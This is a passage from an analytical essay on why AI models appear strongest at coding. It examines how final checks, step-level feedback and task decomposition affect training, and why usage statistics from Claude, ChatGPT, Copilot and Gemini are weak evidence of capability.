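Finer-grained scores also helped. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the model almost never received a reward and improved less. This supports Jason Wei's condition that a good check should rank answers as well as pass or fail them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a language model's judgement of whether two fixes meant the same thing was a better reward than text similarity, which was unreliable when the fixes looked very different.

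Even when training material includes the results of running code, they may add little to a model's performance. *Beyond Code Pairs* (2025) trained a model on conversations about translating Fortran into C++. Removing the execution feedback from the conversations lowered the model's success rate only from 74.10% to 73.93%.

### Final answers and formal proofs

Mathematics has a similar contrast. In competition mathematics, the reward generally depends on whether the final answer exactly matches the key, as Wei and colleagues note. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, a program checks that every step follows from what came before, identifies any step that fails, and shows what remains to be proved.

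AI has advanced very quickly in both competition mathematics, where software can check the final answer, and formal proof, where software can check each step. Rewards for final answers helped DeepSeek-R1 double DeepSeek-V3's score on AIME, and Anthropic's newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Since competition mathematics improved so much without external step-by-step feedback, such feedback can't be necessary for rapid progress.

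Progress in Lean does not show how much its step-by-step messages help, because Lean also has a better final check. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, but Lean won't accept a complete proof that relies on it. Models also use what they have learned from ordinary mathematics when they work in Lean. A fairer test would train two copies of a model on the same theorems, showing one copy Lean's messages at each step and the other only whether the whole proof passed.

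A model can also provide some of its own feedback, as the Qwen3 models do when they check their work before answering. If training on final answers teaches a model to find and fix its mistakes, a final check affects every term in the formula except the number of linked steps. Self-correction could also help explain why the performance of Claude Code and Codex dropped so little when they couldn't run code.

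### Longer finance tasks

Finance has no automatic check like a software compiler. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes analysis tasks from company filings and other public documents. One agent derives an answer from the evidence, a second derives it again without seeing the first answer, and a third compares the two. The system then writes the question and a list of items that a correct answer must contain.

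Chen and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by lengthening some that the model that built them had already solved. Each added layer of reasoning used the result of the previous layer. Six lengthened tasks, each with one to three extra layers, passed their checks. The model's core conclusion was correct in all 12 runs on these tasks, although an automatic estimate of difficulty had predicted success rates of 17% to 78%.

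The experiment is far too small to rule out a constant failure rate, though its result appears to count against one. Under Ord's constant-rate model, an AI that succeeds on 95% of tasks with five layers would succeed on 92% of tasks with eight, and would get 12 out of 12 of those right more than a third of the time. Chen and colleagues also started from tasks that the model could already do, and a correct core conclusion is a lower standard than getting every item right.

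A larger comparison across the finance tasks gives better evidence. Six models together passed 40.3% of tasks with five or six required items and 33.0% of those with 21 or more. If every item carried the same independent risk of error, the second figure would be about 3%. The items aren't a chain of steps, and a model that understands the problem may get most of them right together. Still, the number of required items is clearly a weak predictor of how hard these tasks are.

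Chen and colleagues found that the model's failures came from judgement calls, such as which definition or which version of a disclosure applies. Its core conclusions started to go wrong only when they built new tasks around five kinds of judgement. They chose those five because the model had failed on them before, so the result is partly a product of that selection.

Task length matters much less when most of the risk of failure lies in a few decisions. If a model gets one judgement right 60% of the time and each of 49 routine steps right 99.9% of the time, it completes the task 57% of the time. Doubling the number of routine steps lowers that only to 54%. Feedback on the routine steps would also barely help. If the judgement is about which definition to use, the model would need a warning that it had chosen the wrong one, and company filings don't provide that.

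### What remains entangled

Of the three properties, the final check has the strongest support. Training with it improved models even without credit for individual steps, and in *SWE-RL* even without running the code. Adding credit for steps gave a smaller but useful improvement, but neither software study trained a model on step credit alone, so we don't know how well it would work without a final check.

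Step credit also always depended on the final check in these studies. Cui and colleagues derived it by running the final tests early, and Li and colleagues by running them on alternative attempts. Developers can produce dense feedback this way when they have a reliable check and a restorable environment. A domain without a good check would need separate, reliable judges for the individual steps.

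Division into parts has the least direct evidence because none of these experiments varied it while holding the checks and messages fixed. Lin and colleagues sorted bugs by how many separate places the real fix had changed, expecting feedback to matter more when there were more of them. Of the 13 bugs with at least four such places, Claude Code fixed six when it did not run code and three when it did. This sample is too small to show that feedback does harm, but the result does not support the idea that complicated repairs depend on feedback.

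Dividing a program into parts also makes the other two properties possible. Testing half-finished software is informative only if some parts work before the rest exist, and an error message can point to a faulty function only if the program has separate functions. Writing the program as one inseparable block would remove much of the useful feedback, even if the final test stayed the same.

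## What usage figures can and cannot say about AI capability

People also judge AI's strengths by what others use it for, and coding stands out there too. The June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, puts computer and mathematical work at about 30% of Claude's usage (Anthropic, 2026). That work makes up only 4% of US employment. Figures like these are weak evidence that AI is best at coding, because usage also depends on who the users are and how readily they take up new tools.

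### Three factors behind a usage figure

The amount of AI use for a kind of work is roughly the product of three factors:

*usage = people who do the work × share of them who have adopted AI for it × share of occasions on which AI is good enough to use*

A task's share of usage is this amount divided by the total for all tasks. Only the last factor measures capability.

Suppose a country has 1,000,000 programmers and 400,000 paralegals, and AI is good enough for half the work in each occupation. 80% of the programmers have adopted it, but only 20% of the paralegals:

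*programming: 1,000,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 400,000*

*legal work: 400,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 40,000*

Programming has ten times the usage of legal work, although AI is equally good at both. If AI became good enough to do 90% of legal work, legal usage would rise only to 72,000, still less than a fifth of programming usage.

AI can't be good enough more than 100% of the time, so once it is good enough half the time, further progress can at most double usage unless it also leads more people to adopt AI. The number of people and the adoption rate can easily differ tenfold between occupations. Very large differences in usage are therefore weak evidence of differences in capability, except where AI hardly works at all.

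Usage can also change sharply while capability stays the same. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common on Claude as on an average day in May. Two days later they had dropped sharply.

Adoption varies widely even among people who do similar work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that for most of the tasks in which people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers who do the task have adopted it. These workers can all buy the same models, so much of the difference probably comes from the workers and their employers. Scores for how exposed a task or occupation is to AI explained only some of the variation in adoption.

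The number of people who do a kind of work is also hard to count. In *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI report, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's own. Engineering tasks were among those that users in many other occupations brought to ChatGPT. Dividing coding usage by the number of programmers would therefore overstate how much each programmer uses AI.

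Coding's share of Claude usage looks much less disproportionate when compared with the share of Claude's users who work in computing than with the share of the whole workforce who do. In a survey that Anthropic linked to the usage of about 9,700 people, roughly 30% of respondents worked in computing, about the same as computing's share of usage. The survey left out people with fewer than five sessions and does not represent all users, but it suggests that coding's large share comes mainly from the large number of programmers who use Claude. They may have chosen Claude because it is good at coding.

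### Coding's share at different companies

Usage figures differ widely between companies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify about 1.1 million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans and found that only 4.2% concerned computer programming. The paper contrasts this with the first edition of Anthropic's index, from 2025, which assigned 37% of Claude conversations to computer and mathematical occupations. The index's March 2026 edition gives 35% for February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

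*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, a free Microsoft chatbot. It classifies them by general work activity and does not give a single figure for coding's share.

| Study | What it counts | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first edition (2025) | Claude conversations that may involve a job task | 37% computer and mathematical |
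| Anthropic, March 2026 | Conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer chat product | 35% computer and mathematical |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Claude usage | About 30% computer and mathematical |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Outputs of chat and Cowork, an agent for general tasks | About a sixth code and technical work |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Consumer ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to June 2025 | 4.2% programming |
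| Tomlinson and colleagues | Bing Copilot conversations, January to September 2024 | No figure; the commonest goals were learning, communicating, explaining and writing |

Differences in counting explain part of the gap between ChatGPT and Claude. The 4.2% for programming on ChatGPT is a share of all messages, including personal ones, which had reached 73% of the total by June 2025. The first Claude figure covers only conversations that might involve a job task. Chatterji and colleagues found that "working with computers" made up 4.9% of all ChatGPT messages but 10.8% of work messages. If programming's share rose by the same factor, it would be about 9% of work messages, still less than a third of the 33% they quote for coding in work-related Claude conversations.

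Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in customers and products. Chatterji and colleagues think that Claude and ChatGPT attract different types of users. Their sample also leaves out business plans and the API, which developers use to connect a model to their own software. Programmers do much of their AI work through the API and coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex.

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) similarly omits some usage. It covers about 15 million Gemini interactions but excludes paid API use and Antigravity, Google's coding product. Computing was still among the three occupation groups with the most usage relative to US employment, along with business and finance, and arts and media. So the finding that computing workers use AI unusually heavily doesn't depend on Claude's customers, although the size of the effect does.

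Even within one company's data, usage shares depend on what is counted. If someone asks Claude how a database works, the task belongs to computing but the output is an explanation. This helps explain why the share counted by task is 30% but the share counted by output is only a sixth. Work conversations that build apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Coding therefore probably accounts for a larger share of computation than of conversations. In the API, Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task.

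### Falling shares and early adopters

Coding's share of use has fallen in chat products as more people have started using them. On ChatGPT, technical help (programming, calculation and data analysis) dropped from 12% of messages in July 2024 to around 5% a year later. But total traffic grew from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025. Applying the shares to these totals gives a rise in technical messages from about 54 million a day to about 131 million, which was slower than the growth in other messages.

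The share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai between August 2025 and February 2026 and rose by 14% in the API. The fall came partly from programmers moving to Claude Code and partly from new, more casual users. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total in three months. Anthropic considers this consistent with a standard adoption curve, in which early adopters favour a few high-value uses such as coding and later ones bring a much wider range of tasks.

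Chatterji and colleagues found that work's share of ChatGPT messages fell mainly because existing users changed what they asked for, rather than because new users joined. They do not give the same breakdown for technical help. On Copilot, by contrast, Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the growing variety of tasks to new users, because another analysis of the same period found that individual users' tasks became less varied.

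Coding's share of usage fell while models' time horizons on software tasks grew rapidly. Since that share can halve while AI gets better at coding, the high share among early users was not a good measure of capability either. Those users were, in Anthropic's words, "highly technical", and would have asked for a lot of code even if AI had been equally good at everything.

Early usage can still be evidence of capability, since programmers may have adopted AI early because it was already useful to them. The timing of changes in usage doesn't settle whether that was the reason, because several things changed together. Anthropic noted in its September 2025 report that usage had shifted while models improved, new features appeared and the user base broadened.

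### Success ratings and the tasks people choose to bring

Some studies try to measure capability more directly by rating whether each conversation succeeded. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each transcript, including whether the task succeeded. By these ratings, Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, as it does in METR's tests. Anthropic then used the ratings to estimate how much of each occupation's work Claude can perform. The estimates were high for data entry keyers and database architects.

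Success ratings remove much of the effect of user numbers but introduce a selection problem, because people choose tasks they expect AI to do successfully. Suppose programmers and lawyers each have 100 tasks, and AI can do 60 of the coding tasks but only 20 of the legal ones. Programmers try AI on 90 tasks, and it succeeds on 58. Lawyers are more cautious and try it on 20, and it succeeds on 16. The recorded success rates are 64% for coding and 80% for law, although AI can do three times as many of the coding tasks.

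The Copilot data follow this pattern. In the table below, coverage is the share of a group's work, weighted by importance, that appears in Copilot conversations more than a trivial amount. Completion is the share of the relevant conversations in which a language model judged that Copilot completed the user's task.

| Occupation group | Coverage | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.64 | 0.86 |
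| Office and administrative support | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Legal | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Construction and extraction | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Cleaning and grounds maintenance | 0.15 | 0.94 |

Computing has the highest coverage of the 22 groups but the fourth-lowest completion. Cleaning has higher completion, though Copilot was obviously not better at cleaning than at programming. People asked it about the small part of cleaning work that a chatbot can help with, and those questions were probably easy.

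The completion ratings are also unreliable for individual conversations. A later check measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier's agreement with people was only 0.29 and 0.12, and people's agreement with each other was 0.25. The ratings are more dependable as averages. Across work activities, they correlated at more than 0.75 with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes.

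ChatGPT users seem relatively dissatisfied with technical help. Chatterji and colleagues looked for signs of satisfaction in each user's next message and found 2.7 good interactions for every bad one in technical help, compared with more than seven for self-expression, which includes chitchat. Technical help may have scored lower because its mistakes are easier to notice. A programmer who gets an error message knows immediately that the code is wrong, whereas someone who gets a wrong explanation may never find out.

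Success also depends on the user. Anthropic reports in the March edition that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow task, and about 4 after further controls for model, country and type of use. The more experienced users may have learned to write better requests. They may also have learned which requests to avoid, and the controls can't remove that kind of selection. People who had poor results and stopped using Claude are missing from the data.

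Users also choose different models for different tasks. Paid Claude.ai users chose Opus, the strongest model class at the time, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Differences in raw success rates between tasks would therefore partly reflect differences between models. The worker ratings described earlier avoid most of these problems because researchers chose the tasks and assigned the models. In those ratings, computing answers scored slightly below average.

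### How early use can cause later capability

Usage may also be a cause of capability. Heavy use of AI for a task can improve later models in three ways:

- **Data:** conversations can become training material. ChatGPT's consumer users can opt out of sharing their messages for training, which implies that OpenAI may train on the messages of those who don't.
- **Revenue:** a company earns more by improving work that many customers pay for, as Karpathy argues.
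- **Attention:** developers notice failures in the tasks they do themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company produces more code per person as AI agents spread through it. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. A coding fault in Claude therefore slows down the people who build Claude.

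A small head start can grow quickly under these conditions. Suppose AI is good enough for 50% of the work in each of two fields, and both are equally easy to improve, but the first has ten times as many users. With each new model, a company divides 20 percentage points of improvement between the fields in proportion to usage. After one model, AI is good enough for 68% of the work in the first field and 52% in the second. After two, the figures are 87% and 53%.

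AI would then really be stronger in the heavily used field, but the number of users would have caused the difference. A regression of capability on usage couldn't distinguish this from people using AI most where it already performs best. Verifiability could still affect how quickly usage leads to improvement, because a company that focuses on a field can improve AI there more easily when a program can check the results.

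None of the usage studies measures how strong this loop is, and ChatGPT is evidence against a simple version of it. Writing made up about 40% of work messages on its consumer plans in mid-2025, while programming was a small share of all messages. If companies improved whatever people asked for most, OpenAI's models should be strongest at writing and much weaker at code. OpenAI instead put great effort into coding. Revenue from business customers, the company's own need for software and the ease of training on code seem more likely reasons for this than the number of messages.

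### What usage data can establish

Usage data is good evidence that somebody finds AI useful for a task. If people keep returning to a model for the same work, especially if they pay for it, the model probably meets their standards often enough to be worth the trouble. A lack of usage is much weaker evidence that AI can't do something. People may not have tried, or they may use a product the study leaves out. Iscenko and colleagues make a similar point about Gemini's logs, which capture current adoption and not everything the technology could do.

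Usage is also the most direct evidence of where AI is entering people's work, particularly when researchers can compare it with the time people spend on each task. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of scientists' Claude sessions and an estimated 27.6% of their working time. Scientists therefore used Claude for data analysis only slightly more than their working time would predict. In Claude Code, data analysis made up 48.1% of sessions, so the result again depends on which product is measured.

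A sudden change in usage after a release can show that a new feature has become good enough to attract people. Images and other media rose from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7% in the year to July 2025, with a large spike in April, after OpenAI released new image-generation capabilities. User numbers don't usually change that much in a month, so the improvement is the most likely cause. Yet people were often unhappy with the results. This category had the lowest satisfaction of any, at 1.7 good interactions for each bad one.

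Usage data may be most valuable for separating the four explanations as a measure of developer priority, which the task indices lack. A company has a commercial reason to improve its models at the work its customers pay for, and it knows what that work is. The measure would have to include API and business use and predate the improvement it is meant to explain. Outsiders can rarely construct one because, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges, a handful of companies hold most of the data, and the analyses they publish often address the companies' own questions.
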